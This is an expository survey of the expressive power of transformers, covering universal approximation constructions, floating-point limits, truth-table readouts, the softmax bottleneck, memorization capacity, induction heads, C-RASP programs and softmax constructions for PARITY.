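Later work computed the contextual mapping with far fewer attention layers. Kim and colleagues (2023) needed $2n$ attention layers to memorize a finite set of sequences. Kajitsuka and Sato (2023), in *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?*, needed only one layer with one softmax head. They also proved that a single layer of average-hard attention cannot compute a contextual mapping for arbitrary inputs, however many heads it has. This limit does not apply to the slot construction, because a feed-forward layer first gives every pair of token and position its own coordinate.

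Kajitsuka and Sato use the same numbers as values and as scores. For a list of numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the head returns

$$\frac{\sum_i a_i e^{a_i}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}.$$

When the numbers are far enough apart, each one has a much larger weight than the next smaller one, somewhat like the digits of a positional code, except that the weights come from the tokens rather than their positions. The method requires every token in a sequence to be different, which positional encodings can ensure. Adding one feed-forward network before the head and another after it then gives a universal approximator. Kajitsuka and Sato add that the contextual mapping extends easily to masked attention.

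Saving layers in this way can require much more precision. In their theorem, the guaranteed gap between two codes shrinks exponentially in the fourth power of the vocabulary size. For ten distinct tokens, a model would need more than 100,000 bits to resolve a gap that small, whereas a position-weighted sum for the same tokens needs about 35. The true gaps may be much wider. The feed-forward networks still have to store the table of outputs. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026) still uses this one-layer mapping to bound the error for functions that satisfy a smoothness condition.

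Abbasi and Hooshmand describe other reductions. Sparse attention, in which each token attends to only a few others, is still universal if information can travel between all positions, and the number of connections need only grow linearly with $n$. Two attention layers with no feed-forward step are also enough for universality. Other results bound the worst-case error instead of the average error.

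Abbasi and Hooshmand cite a result by Luo and colleagues that transformers are not universal if their only positional information is relative distances inside the softmax. Such transformers cannot approximate some continuous functions. For example, they cannot distinguish the prefixes 0, 00 and 000, because every weighted average of identical tokens is the same, so the hidden state does not record the position.

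### One block in a loop

A looped transformer applies the same block of weights again and again. In *On Expressive Power of Looped Transformers*, Xu and Sato (2025) proved that a single block can approximate any continuous permutation-equivariant function if it runs often enough. The block has two heads of size 1, a hidden state of $17d + 9$ coordinates and $49d + 25$ hidden units, whatever the sequence length $N$ or the accuracy. After arranging the token identifiers $z_1 > z_2 > \dots > z_N$ in decreasing order, the network gives the sequence the number

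$$\delta^{-d(N-1)} z_1 + \dots + \delta^{-d} z_{N-1} + z_N.$$

Each weight is $\delta^{-d}$ times the next, so the block needs to store only this factor, and it computes the sum in $N$ loops. Mapping the results to outputs takes about $2\delta^{-(N+1)d}$ more loops. In the earlier example of ten one-dimensional tokens and $\delta = 0.1$, that is about 200 billion. The number of bits in the block's parameters also grows exponentially with $N$. This is unavoidable, because a fixed number of parameters can hold an exponentially large table only if they have exponentially many bits.

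Looping adds its own error because the block works through the table one entry per loop with fixed weights. Its output may differ from an entry by as much as the largest jump between neighbouring entries. Xu and Sato limit this error by placing similar tokens and contexts next to each other. They also show that using a different scaling vector for each loop lets the feed-forward step reproduce the table exactly.

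In their experiments, a similar change helped trained models. On computing the edit distance between strings, at the larger of two input sizes, a standard 12-layer transformer reached 41.4% accuracy and a looped transformer with 100 loops reached 47.7%. Adding scaling that depended on the loop raised accuracy to 88.3%. This supports the diagnosis that fixed weights limit looped models, but it does not show that the trained models compute anything like the sequence number above.

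### The theorem with rounding

Yun and colleagues assume exact real numbers. In *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, Park, Park and Hwang (2026) study transformers that round after every operation. Let $p$ be the number of bits the format stores after the leading digit. Without positional encodings, these transformers can still represent every permutation-equivariant function on sequences of up to $6 \cdot 2^p - 2$ tokens, but not all of them on sequences of $9 \cdot 2^p$ tokens or more. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, $p = 7$ and the two limits are 766 and 1,152 tokens. For an 8-bit format with $p = 3$, they are 46 and 72.

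The limit arises because a model that keeps adding the same number eventually reaches a total so large that the next addition is lost to rounding. From then on, the total no longer reflects how many copies the model has added. Hardware that accumulates sums at higher precision would raise the limit.

Rounding also affects positional encodings. Park and colleagues prove that adding any nonzero constant to every number in a floating-point format gives the same result for at least two of them, so adding a positional encoding to the token embeddings can make different inputs identical. They avoid this by storing the position in a separate coordinate. With that change, floating-point transformers can represent every function on sequences of a given length, as long as the format can give each position a different number.

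## Reading an output from the stored prefix

Once a hidden state identifies the prefix, the readout map can look up the answer in a truth table. The table's size grows exponentially with the number of bits the map reads. Most functions don't have a much smaller readout, but many functions people care about do.

### The truth table

Let the readout receive $m$ bits $x_1, \dots, x_m$, and let $f$ be any function of them. There are $2^m$ possible lists of bits, and Yang and colleagues give the feed-forward layer one hidden unit for each. The unit for the list $\xi$ computes

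$$h_\xi(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i:\,\xi_i = 1} x_i \;-\; \sum_{i:\,\xi_i = 0} x_i \;-\; |\xi| + 1\Big),$$

where $|\xi|$ is the number of ones in $\xi$. If $x = \xi$, the first sum is $|\xi|$ and the second is 0, so the unit returns 1. Each bit in which $x$ differs from $\xi$ lowers the value inside the ReLU by 1, so a single mismatch brings the unit down to 0. Exactly one unit is active on any input. If the unit for $\xi$ has output weight $f(\xi)$, the layer returns $f(x)$.

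For the parity of three bits, $f$ is 1 when the number of ones is even. Four lists meet this condition: 000, 011, 101 and 110. The other four units have output weight 0, so the layer can leave them out. The last two columns give the value inside each ReLU for the inputs 101 and 111:

| Unit | Inside the ReLU | Input 101 | Input 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | $1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3$ | −1 | −2 |
| 011 | $-x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 1$ | −1 | 0 |
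| 101 | $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 1$ | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | $x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - 1$ | −1 | 0 |
| Output | sum after ReLU | 1 | 0 |

### Every function of a bounded prefix

The slot encoding holds $NA$ bits for an alphabet of $A$ symbols and prefixes of up to $N$ tokens. Most lists of $NA$ bits never occur, because a slot cannot contain two tokens at once. The table therefore needs only one unit for each actual prefix, which makes

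$$M = A + A^2 + \dots + A^N$$

units in total. Adding this table as a third layer completes the construction and proves an existence theorem. For every $A$, every $N$ and every yes-or-no function $f$ on prefixes of up to $N$ tokens, there is a three-layer transformer that computes $f$ at every position.

Its hidden states have $NA + N + A + 1$ coordinates, the last of which holds the answer. The feed-forward layers use $NA$ units to bind tokens to positions, $2NA$ to clip the averages and $M$ as a table to look up the answer. For bits ($A = 2$) and $N = 4$, the width is 15 and there are 54 hidden units, 30 of them in the table. Changing only the table's 30 output weights gives all $2^{30}$ functions, about a billion. For bits, the table needs about 2.1 million units when $N = 20$ and $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ when $N = 100$.

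The same network can produce a next-token distribution if it has one answer coordinate for each possible next token. The unit for a prefix then writes the logarithms of the desired probabilities into those coordinates, and softmax recovers the probabilities. These probabilities must all be positive, because softmax never returns exactly zero. To allow zeros, *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2024) replaces softmax with a function called sparsemax.

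Storing the prefix as a position-weighted sum does not shrink the table. The pair $(y_t, t)$ identifies the prefix, and since $y_t$ lies between 1 and $A$, the single number $y_t + At$ does too. Yang and colleagues give a recipe for computing a piecewise linear function of one number with $n + 1$ hidden units, where $n$ is the number of pieces. Fitting arbitrary answers at $M$ points takes about $M$ pieces, so the recipe uses about $M$ hidden units. Some of the pieces are also extremely steep, because neighbouring codes can be as close as about $B^{-N}$. The last feed-forward layers in the universality proof of Yun and colleagues form a table of the same kind.

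### Why most functions need exponential size

A network with $P$ parameters of $p$ bits each has at most $2^{Pp}$ settings, so it can compute at most $2^{Pp}$ functions. There are $A^N$ strings of length $N$ and therefore $2^{A^N}$ yes-or-no functions on them. To represent every one, an architecture needs

$$P \cdot p \;\ge\; A^N.$$

An architecture that falls short by 20 bits can compute at most one function in a million. Like the storage bound, this bound holds for any number of layers and any kind of attention, provided that everything outside the $P$ parameters, such as the positional encoding, is the same for all functions.

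A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters has $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, which is less than $2^{44}$, so there are functions of 44 bits that it cannot compute with any weights. It can compute only a vanishingly small fraction of the functions of 50 bits.

The truth table comes close to this limit in one respect. Its incoming weights are the same for every $f$, and only the output weights change. The output weights store one bit per prefix, which is exactly the information needed to specify an arbitrary yes-or-no function.

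Counting shows that hard functions are the overwhelming majority without identifying any of them. Parity isn't one. The truth table uses $2^{m-1}$ units for it, but the answer depends only on the number of ones, $s = x_1 + \dots + x_m$. For three bits,

$$f = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(s) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)$$

gives 1, 0, 1, 0 for $s = 0, 1, 2, 3$. Continuing the zigzag takes one unit per bit, so 100 units compute the parity of 100 bits, where the truth table would need about $6 \times 10^{29}$. Any other function of the count costs at most about the same. MAJORITY is cheaper still, because comparing $s$ with $m/2$ takes no hidden units at all. Functions that depend on only a few positions also have small readouts. If $k$ bits determine the answer, a table of $2^k$ units is enough, however long the prefix.

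### Information a linear readout cannot use

MAJORITY needs no hidden layer because a linear readout can compute it by comparing a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates with a threshold $\theta$. A linear readout cannot compute parity even for two bits, although the state contains both bits and so determines their parity. The reason is the same one that prevents a linear map from binding a token to its position. The weighted sums for 00 and 11 add up to the same total as those for 01 and 10, so the first two sums cannot both lie on one side of $\theta$ while the other two lie on the other side.

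A linear readout can compute 14 of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two bits, all except parity and its opposite, but only 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four bits. A linear readout from $d$ coordinates can produce every possible labelling of at most $d + 1$ hidden states. The truth table avoids this limit by expanding the state so that each prefix has its own coordinate in the hidden layer. Every function of the prefix is linear in those coordinates.

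How easily a bit can be read also depends on the encoding. The position-weighted code that favours early tokens puts the three-bit strings in the order 000, 001, 010 and so on up to 111. One threshold in the middle separates strings that begin with 0 from strings that begin with 1, but no single threshold can recover the last bit, because it changes at every step. A slot encoding gives each bit its own coordinate, so all three are equally easy to read.

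The same limit applies to the next attention layer, because value vectors are linear functions of the hidden state. The slot construction therefore binds tokens to positions in a feed-forward layer before it averages them. Similarly, a linear probe, a classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states, can miss information that the states contain.

### The softmax bottleneck

A language model's last step is linear too, apart from the softmax. Let $h_c$ be the final hidden state after the prefix $c$, with $d$ coordinates, and let $w_x$ be the output matrix's row for token $x$. Then

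$$\log P(x \mid c) = w_x \cdot h_c - \log Z_c,$$

where $Z_c$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Now imagine a matrix of these log-probabilities, with one row per prefix and one column per token. Its rank is the smallest number of rows from which weighted sums can produce all the others. The dot products alone form a matrix of rank at most $d$, and subtracting $\log Z_c$ from each row can raise the rank by at most 1.

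*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) shows that if the matrix of true log-probabilities has rank above $d + 1$, the model gets the distribution wrong for at least one prefix, no matter how powerful its other layers are. The next-token construction above avoids this problem because it has a separate coordinate for every token.

An example with four prefixes and four tokens shows the effect. After each prefix, a different token should have probability 0.8 and the other three should have 0.067 each. Matching all four distributions exactly takes a width of 3. With a width of 2, the four token vectors can sit at equal distances around a circle, with each hidden state pointing at the correct token. Lengthening the hidden state raises that token's probability smoothly from ¼ towards 1, so it can be exactly 0.8. But the two neighbours on the circle then get 0.094 each,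 and the opposite token gets 0.011.

The circle works for any number of tokens. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that a width of 2 is enough to give the most likely token its correct probability to any precision, whatever the vocabulary size. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) extends this to the top $m$ tokens. It also shows that even a random output matrix can represent their probabilities accurately for rather large $m$, so the bottleneck mainly restricts the less likely tokens.

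How much the rank limit matters for natural language depends on the rank of the true distributions, which nobody can observe directly. Yang, Dai and colleagues conjectured that this rank is high because the next word depends on context in many subtle ways. They replaced the single softmax of a recurrent network with a weighted average of several, which removes the limit. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, perplexity (a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next word) fell from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. The improvement fits the conjecture, although the averaging could also help for other reasons.

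A more direct test suggests the opposite. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) counted which tokens followed each of about 84,000 strings from the training data of the Pythia models, then fitted a matrix of rank 2,560, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, to the resulting distributions. The fit was far closer than any trained Pythia model came, including the one with 12 billion parameters, so something other than the rank limit keeps the models from matching the data for these strings. However, each string's vector could be chosen freely in the fit, whereas a model has to compute it from the text. Training also involves about 300 billion predictions, and matching all of them could require a higher rank.

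The output matrix can also hinder training. Each prediction produces an error for every token in the vocabulary, and these errors pass back through the matrix into only $d$ coordinates. In five families of language models, Godey and Artzi found that this step removed 95–99% of the error signal's magnitude. They also trained a model with 576 coordinates on an artificial language in which each text repeats one randomly chosen token. Two coordinates are enough to represent this language, but learning became harder as the vocabulary grew, and with 131,072 tokens the model failed to converge properly at any learning rate they tried.

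### Fitting a list of pairs

Training data covers only some prefixes, so a transformer can fit it without storing a full table. How many parameters does it need to reproduce arbitrary labels for $K$ input sequences? A truth table restricted to those inputs needs $K$ hidden units, one per input-label pair. Nilsson showed in 1965 that $K - 1$ hidden units suffice for a network with one hidden layer.

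Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, reduced the number of parameters to about $\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and proved that no transformer can memorize the data with substantially fewer. Their network is 14 coordinates wide, and its depth grows like $\sqrt{K}$. A first feed-forward network turns each token into a number, chosen so that different sequences have different sums. A single attention layer averages these numbers, and a second feed-forward network maps the average to the label.

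This is consistent with the counting argument. There are $2^K$ ways to label $K$ inputs with yes or no, so the parameters must hold about $K$ bits in total. Each parameter in the construction has about $\sqrt{K}$ bits, and the network packs many labels into the digits of one number. For a million pairs, it uses roughly a thousand parameters of a thousand bits each. With 16-bit parameters, the network would need at least $K/16$ parameters, a number that grows in proportion to $K$.

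The result also requires a minimum distance between different token vectors. Sontag proved in 1997 that, without such a condition, fitting $K$ arbitrary points takes at least $(K-1)/2$ parameters. If every one of the $n$ tokens in a sequence has its own label, the number rises to about $\sqrt{nK}$. Kajitsuka and Sato proved that this many are necessary for average-hard attention, but whether the same holds for softmax remains open. They conclude that the feed-forward layers are the bottleneck, since one averaging step is enough to distinguish the sequences.

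In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact in a set through training. Each fact consisted of a subject, a relation and a randomly chosen object, which the model had to name. The required width grew only logarithmically, and a model with 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table memorized 49,920 facts.

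Most of the information was in the embedding table, which had a row for every entity and contained 99% of all parameters. Including the embedding parameters, the larger models stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, so total size grew roughly in proportion to the information. Another experiment held the number of facts at 9,216 and reduced the number of entities from 9,216 to 96. This made the table much shorter, and the model needed a width of 45 instead of 6.

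These capacities also depended on extensive tuning and up to 40,000 passes through the data. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew roughly as $K^{0.75}$.

Some of their datasets contained regularities. In one, every relation was symmetric, so each fact implied its reverse. With 360 or more facts, models could learn this dataset at a smaller width than they needed for random facts, but only with the full tuning. The models apparently used this regularity to save space. The test covered only facts seen in training, so it does not show that a model would infer the reverse of a new fact.

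Fitting a set of input-output pairs doesn't determine what a network does on other inputs. Suppose a network fits the parity labels of 200 of the 256 eight-bit strings. The other 56 strings can have any labels, so $2^{56}$ functions fit those 200 labels. A truth table for the 200 strings returns 0 on all the others, which is wrong for those with an even number of ones. The zigzag readout computes parity correctly on all 256 strings with eight hidden units.

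## Constructions that look up and count instead of storing everything

The zigzag readout for parity needs only the number of ones in the prefix, which fits in one coordinate however long the prefix is. Other functions depend on a single token that attention can retrieve from its position. For functions like these, a construction can use the same number of weights at every input length, although the values inside the network often have to grow with the length.

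### Looking up a position

Suppose the hidden state at position $i$ contains a number $q$, and the model needs the value stored at position $q$. If the positional encoding supplies $j$ and $j^2$, a head can use the query $(q, 1)$ and the keys $(2j, -j^2)$. Ignoring the factor $\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$, which the query matrix can absorb, the score is

$$s_{i,j} = 2qj - j^2 = q^2 - (j - q)^2.$$

The score peaks at $j = q$ and falls by the square of the distance from $q$. For $q = 5$, positions 3 to 7 score 21, 24, 25, 24 and 21. Yang and colleagues take this construction from Barceló and colleagues. It uses five coordinates: $q$, a constant 1, $j$, $j^2$ and the value.

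Hard attention returns the value at $q$ exactly. Softmax gives each position a weight proportional to $e^{-(j-q)^2}$, so position $q$ gets only about 56% of the total and its two neighbours get most of the rest. If the scores are 10 times larger, each neighbour gets $e^{-10}$ times the weight of position $q$, and positions two steps away get $e^{-40}$ times as much. All the other positions together then get about $2e^{-10}$, or 0.009%, of the total weight. This share stays about the same for inputs of any length because distant positions add almost nothing. The general bound of $2ne^{-\gamma}$ covers the worse case where every other position scores just $\gamma$ below the best, and for $\gamma = 10$ it gives no guarantee beyond about 22,000 tokens.

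Precision sets the limit instead. Storing the squares of positions up to $N$ exactly takes about $2\log_2 N$ bits each, or 34 bits for 100,000 positions. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has 8 significant bits and represents every square only up to position 16. The squares are exact up to position 4,096 with 32-bit floats and up to about 95 million with double precision. By comparison, a position-weighted sum in double precision holds 33 base-3 digits.

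Yang and colleagues describe several other ways to encode positions for a lookup. They differ in width and in the gap between the best score and the next:

| Encoding of positions up to $N$ | Width | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| one-hot vectors | order $N$ | 1 |
| nearly orthogonal vectors | order $\log N$ | ½ |
| $j$ and $j^2$ | constant | 1 |
| normalized vector $(j, 1, -j, -1)$ | constant | about $2/q^4$ |

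Random vectors with entries $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$ are nearly orthogonal with high probability. For 100,000 positions, the formula in Yang and colleagues requires about 2,300 coordinates, compared with 100,000 for one-hot vectors.

The normalized vector has a tiny gap, but it stays the same when its inputs are scaled by a common factor. This is useful because attention computes averages, so a model often has $q/i$ and $1/i$ rather than $q$ itself. Layer normalization removes the factor of $1/i$. The lookup with $j^2$ also finds the right position from $q/i$ and $1/i$, but its scores and their gap shrink by a factor of $i$. Hard attention still works with the smaller gap, but softmax needs a scaling factor that grows with the input.

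### The previous token and the induction head

A predecessor head copies the previous token into a free block of the hidden state. It is a lookup with $q = i - 1$, so its scores are $2(i-1)j - j^2$. Position 1 has no previous token, so a feed-forward unit has to set the block to zero there.

With rightmost unique-hard attention, the positional encoding $(-1)^j$ is enough to look up the previous position. One head scores even positions higher than odd ones and breaks ties to the right, so at an odd position $i$ it selects $i - 1$. A second head scores odd positions higher, so it selects $i - 1$ when $i$ is even. The feed-forward layer keeps the first head's output when $i$ is odd and the second's when $i$ is even. A uniform average of $-(-1)^j$ identifies the first position, since it equals 1 there and is at most ⅓ afterwards.

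An induction head continues a pattern that has occurred before. If the current token is A, the head finds the most recent earlier A and returns the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues coined the term in 2021. The construction takes two layers:

1. The predecessor head writes the previous token's one-hot vector next to the current token's.
2. In the next layer, the query is the current token, the key at position $j$ is the *previous* token stored there, and the value is the token at $j$. The score is 1 where the stored token matches and 0 elsewhere. Rightmost unique-hard attention selects the last match.

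Yang and colleagues use the string ACABDACDCA. After the first layer, the stored predecessors are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | C | A | B | D | A | C | D | C | A |
| Predecessor | – | A | C | A | B | D | A | C | D | C |
| Output | A | C | C | B | D | B | A | A | D | C |

At position 10 the current token is A. Positions 2, 4 and 7 each follow an A, so the head selects position 7, the rightmost of these, and returns C. At position 4 the current token is B, which has not occurred before, so all scores are 0. The head then selects the rightmost position, which is position 4 itself, and returns B.

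The width depends on the vocabulary size but not on the input length. A single-layer transformer, however, has to grow with the input to compute this function.

At position 10, average-hard attention would instead average the tied values C, B and C, returning ⅔ C and ⅓ B. These weights are the fractions of earlier A's that each letter followed, so the same head now estimates how likely each continuation is.

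### Counting, RASP and C-RASP

A head that scores all positions in the prefix equally returns the fraction of them that have a given property. Two such fractions at the same position have the same denominator, so the model can compare two counts without computing either one. For example, ones outnumber zeros exactly when the difference of the two fractions is positive, so a single head computes MAJORITY. To compare a count with a constant, such as 3, the model also needs the reciprocal of the length. A special token at the start of the input provides it, because averaging a coordinate that is 1 only at that token gives $1/(t+1)$ after $t$ further tokens.

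Writing out matrices for every such step soon becomes tedious. In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published RASP, a programming language whose basic operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A selector specifies which positions each position attends to, an aggregate operation averages the values at those positions, and element-wise operations represent the feed-forward layers.

A RASP program does not by itself prove that a standard transformer can compute the function it describes. Yang and Chiang (2024) list three reasons in *Counting Like Transformers*. RASP assumes average-hard attention. Its selectors may use any relation between two positions, including ones that a dot product of queries and keys cannot express. Its element-wise operations may be any computable function.

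Yang and Chiang therefore designed C-RASP, a more restricted version that compiles exactly into causal transformers with softmax attention, at every input length and without positional encodings. Each variable is either true-or-false or a whole number, and has a value at every position. The only operation that moves information between positions is $\#[j \le i]\,P(j)$, which counts the positions up to $i$ where $P$ is true. The other operations work within a single position, where they add, subtract or compare counts and combine true-or-false values.

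Their program for balanced brackets has seven lines:

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $O(i) := \#[j \le i]\ \text{open}(j)$ | opening brackets so far |
| $C(i) := \#[j \le i]\ \text{close}(j)$ | closing brackets so far |
| $V(i) := O(i) < C(i)$ | violation: too many closing brackets |
| $N(i) := \#[j \le i]\ V(j)$ | violations so far |
| $M(i) := (N(i) = 0)$ | no violation yet |
| $B(i) := (O(i) = C(i))$ | equal numbers |
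| $D(i) := M(i) \wedge B(i)$ | balanced |

The value of $D$ at the last position is the answer. On the valid string(()) the program computes:

| | ( | ) | ( | ( | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $O$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $C$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $V$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $N$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $D$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |

The invalid string)(() also has three brackets of each kind, but the third bracket closes something that was never open:

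| | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $O$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| $C$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| $V$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $N$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $D$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The program counts violations, which depend on other counts, so its counting has depth two and the compiled transformer has two layers. In the first layer, uniform attention computes $O(i)/(i+1)$ and $C(i)/(i+1)$, and the feed-forward step compares them. The second layer does the same for $N$. Each variable takes two coordinates, a number and its negative, because of layer normalization. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) gives the width as twice the number of variables plus a constant.

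The comparison is difficult because the difference between the two fractions can be very small. It is −¼ at the third bracket of the invalid string, but on a long input it could be as small as one over the length. The feed-forward layer clips all coordinates to the same small magnitude, keeping their signs, and layer normalization then enlarges them to ±1. This works at every length only if normalization divides by the exact standard deviation. Software adds a small constant to the variance, typically $10^{-5}$, to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, the amplification starts to weaken when differences fall to about 0.003, which can happen after a few hundred tokens.

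C-RASP programs can also recognize the language of strings with $n$ a's, then $n$ b's, then $n$ c's, which no context-free grammar can generate. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) considers causal transformers without positional encodings that round every number to a fixed precision, except for the sums and the division inside attention. It shows that with $k$ layers, these transformers recognize exactly the languages that C-RASP programs of depth $k$ define, and that each additional layer lets them recognize more languages. For example, two layers can check that a string consists of four alternating blocks of a's and b's, such as aabbbab, but they cannot check for five.

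Without the exception for attention, uniform averages would round to zero on long inputs. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports that fixed-precision transformers are equivalent to a smaller language, C-RASP₊, which has no negative coefficients. C-RASP₊ can compare a count with a constant but not with another count, so it cannot express MAJORITY.

### What counting costs when the task is retrieval

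C-RASP has no lookup, because every position averages over its whole prefix and the current token cannot change which earlier positions contribute. Altabaa and colleagues proved that C-RASP therefore cannot express the induction task for an alphabet of four or more symbols.

Their proof starts from the known result that, in strings of a's, b's and e's, no C-RASP program can detect two b's with only e's between them. Suppose we replace each a with "qa", each b with "qb" and each e with "ee". At any q, the induction task asks for the letter after the previous q, which is the last letter of the original string that was not an e. For example, "beb" becomes "qbeeqb", and the answer at the second q is b. A C-RASP program for induction could therefore be used to detect the two b's, which is impossible. The two-layer induction head does not contradict the equivalence with C-RASP, because it relies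 on positional encodings.

When the number of items is fixed, C-RASP can do retrieval, but at a high price. Altabaa and colleagues measured it with a task that has one parameter, $m$. The input lists all $2^m$ keys of $m$ signs each, and every key comes with a value of +1 or −1. A final query repeats one of the keys, and the model has to return its value. With $L = 2^m$, they proved:

- Every C-RASP program for the task contains at least $L/\log_2(L+1)$ different counts, which is of order $2^m/m$.
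- A transformer with uniform attention, $D$ layers and $p$-bit numbers needs a width of order $2^m/(D(p+m))$.
- One softmax head solves the task with width $m + 2$.

The first bound follows from how much the program must store. Any of the $L$ values could be needed when the query arrives, so the counts have to record all of them beforehand. There are $2^L$ ways to assign the values. Each of $s$ counts lies between 0 and $L$, so together they distinguish at most $(L+1)^s$ cases. Hence $(L+1)^s \ge 2^L$, and taking logarithms gives the bound. For $m = 10$ the program needs at least 103 counts, while the softmax head has width 12. For $m = 20$ it needs at least 52,429 counts, while the head has width 22.

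The softmax head takes the dot product of the query with each key, which is $m$ for the matching key and 2 lower for every sign that differs. After multiplying the scores by $\frac{1}{2}\ln(3m)$, a key that differs in $t$ signs has $(3m)^{-t}$ times the weight of the matching key. For $m = 10$, the matching item gets 41.9% of the weight. The query position gets the same weight, but its value is 0. The other 1,023 items share 16.2%, too little to reverse the output's sign even if all of them have the opposite value. The difference between the matching item's weight and the other items' combined weight stays above ¼ for every $m$, and numbers with $O(\log m)$ bits are precise enough.

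The gap is exponential in $m$, but the input also contains $2^m$ items. Relative to input length, counting therefore needs a program of almost linear size, while the width of the softmax head grows logarithmically. At a realistic size of 100 layers, 16-bit numbers and a million items, the bound for uniform attention requires a width of only about 290. The difference does appear in small trained models. Softmax attention solved the task at every $m$ from 2 to 6, while uniform attention fell to about 55% accuracy at $m = 6$, close to guessing.

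The equivalence proved by Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang still holds, because it concerns which languages the models can recognize and sets no limit on program size. Their translation into C-RASP creates separate counts for each of exponentially many possible query vectors. Altabaa and colleagues proved that no translation can avoid exponential growth.

### A transformer for PARITY

C-RASP cannot express PARITY either, since it can compare counts but cannot tell whether a count is even. A lookup can. If a start token is at position 0 and $m$ of the $t$ bits after it are ones, a uniform head can compute $m/(t+1)$ and $1/(t+1)$. A head in the next layer uses these two numbers as its query and $(2j, -j^2)$ as the key at position $j$, so its scores peak at $j = m$. If the value at position $j$ is $(-1)^j$, this second head returns 1 when $m$ is even and −1 when it is odd. Two layers of average-hard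 attention therefore compute PARITY at every length, even under a causal mask. Softmax attention would spread its weight over roughly $\sqrt{t}$ neighbouring positions, whose values of 1 and −1 nearly cancel.

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, found a construction that does work with softmax. It has two layers, two heads, nine coordinates and no causal mask. A classification token at position 0 attends to the whole string and gives the answer. Let $n$ be the length including this token and $k$ the number of ones. The positional encoding supplies $i/n$ and $(-1)^i$ at each position $i$.

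1. Uniform attention writes $k/n$ and $1/n$ into every hidden state.
2. At each position $i$, three ReLU units compute
$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(k-i-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(k-i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(k-i+1)}{n},$$
which is $1/n$ if $i = k$ and 0 everywhere else. The position whose number equals the count now has a flag.
3. In the second layer, one head at the classification token gives more weight to odd positions and the other gives more to even positions. Both average the flag, and the network subtracts the second result from the first.

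The difference $s$ is positive if $k$ is odd and negative if it is even. For even $n$ it equals

$$s = \pm\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2},$$

where the constant $c$ sets how strongly the heads prefer their positions. One factor of $1/n$ comes from the flag and the other from attention, which divides its weight among $n$ positions. The output is the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$ that the number of ones is odd. Take the string 10110, for which $n = 6$ and $k = 3$. The flag is at position 3, which is odd, so $s$ is positive and the answer is correct.

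Chiang and Cholak implemented the network and found it perfectly accurate on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but its confidence collapses as strings get longer. The table takes $\tanh c$ to be 1, its upper limit, and gives the result for an odd number of ones. Cross-entropy measures the penalty for an uncertain prediction, and a coin toss scores 1 bit:

| $n$ | $s$ | Probability of "odd" | Cross-entropy (bits) |
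|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.056 | 0.514 | 0.960 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.505 | 0.986 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.50005 | 0.99986 |
| 1,000 | 0.000002 | 0.5000005 | 0.9999986 |

In bfloat16, the probability for an odd string would round to exactly ½ from $n = 16$ onwards. Hahn predicted in 2020 that confidence would fall this way, because changing one token in this kind of transformer changes the output by at most $O(1/n)$.

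Layer normalization can restore the model's confidence. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that keeps only $s$ and $-s$ and sets the other coordinates to zero. Normalization then rescales the pair to a fixed size, so the output weights can make the cross-entropy as small as desired at every length. This requires exact division, as in the C-RASP comparison. When Chiang and Cholak added the usual small constant to the variance, the cross-entropy again approached 1 bit on long strings.

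Another weakness of the encoding $i/n$ is that it depends on the length of the input. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) removes this dependence but uses a third layer. The construction relies on the fact that a uniform average of positional encodings can equal any function $f(n)$ of the length. This holds if $p(1) = f(1)$ and $p(i) = i f(i) - (i-1) f(i-1)$, since the first $n$ terms then sum to $n f(n)$. The first layer computes $\ln n$ this way, along with other functions of the length. The second computes a number from which each position can derive a score that is highest at position $k$. The third multiplies these scores by a large function of $n$ and retrieves $(-1)^k$ from that position.

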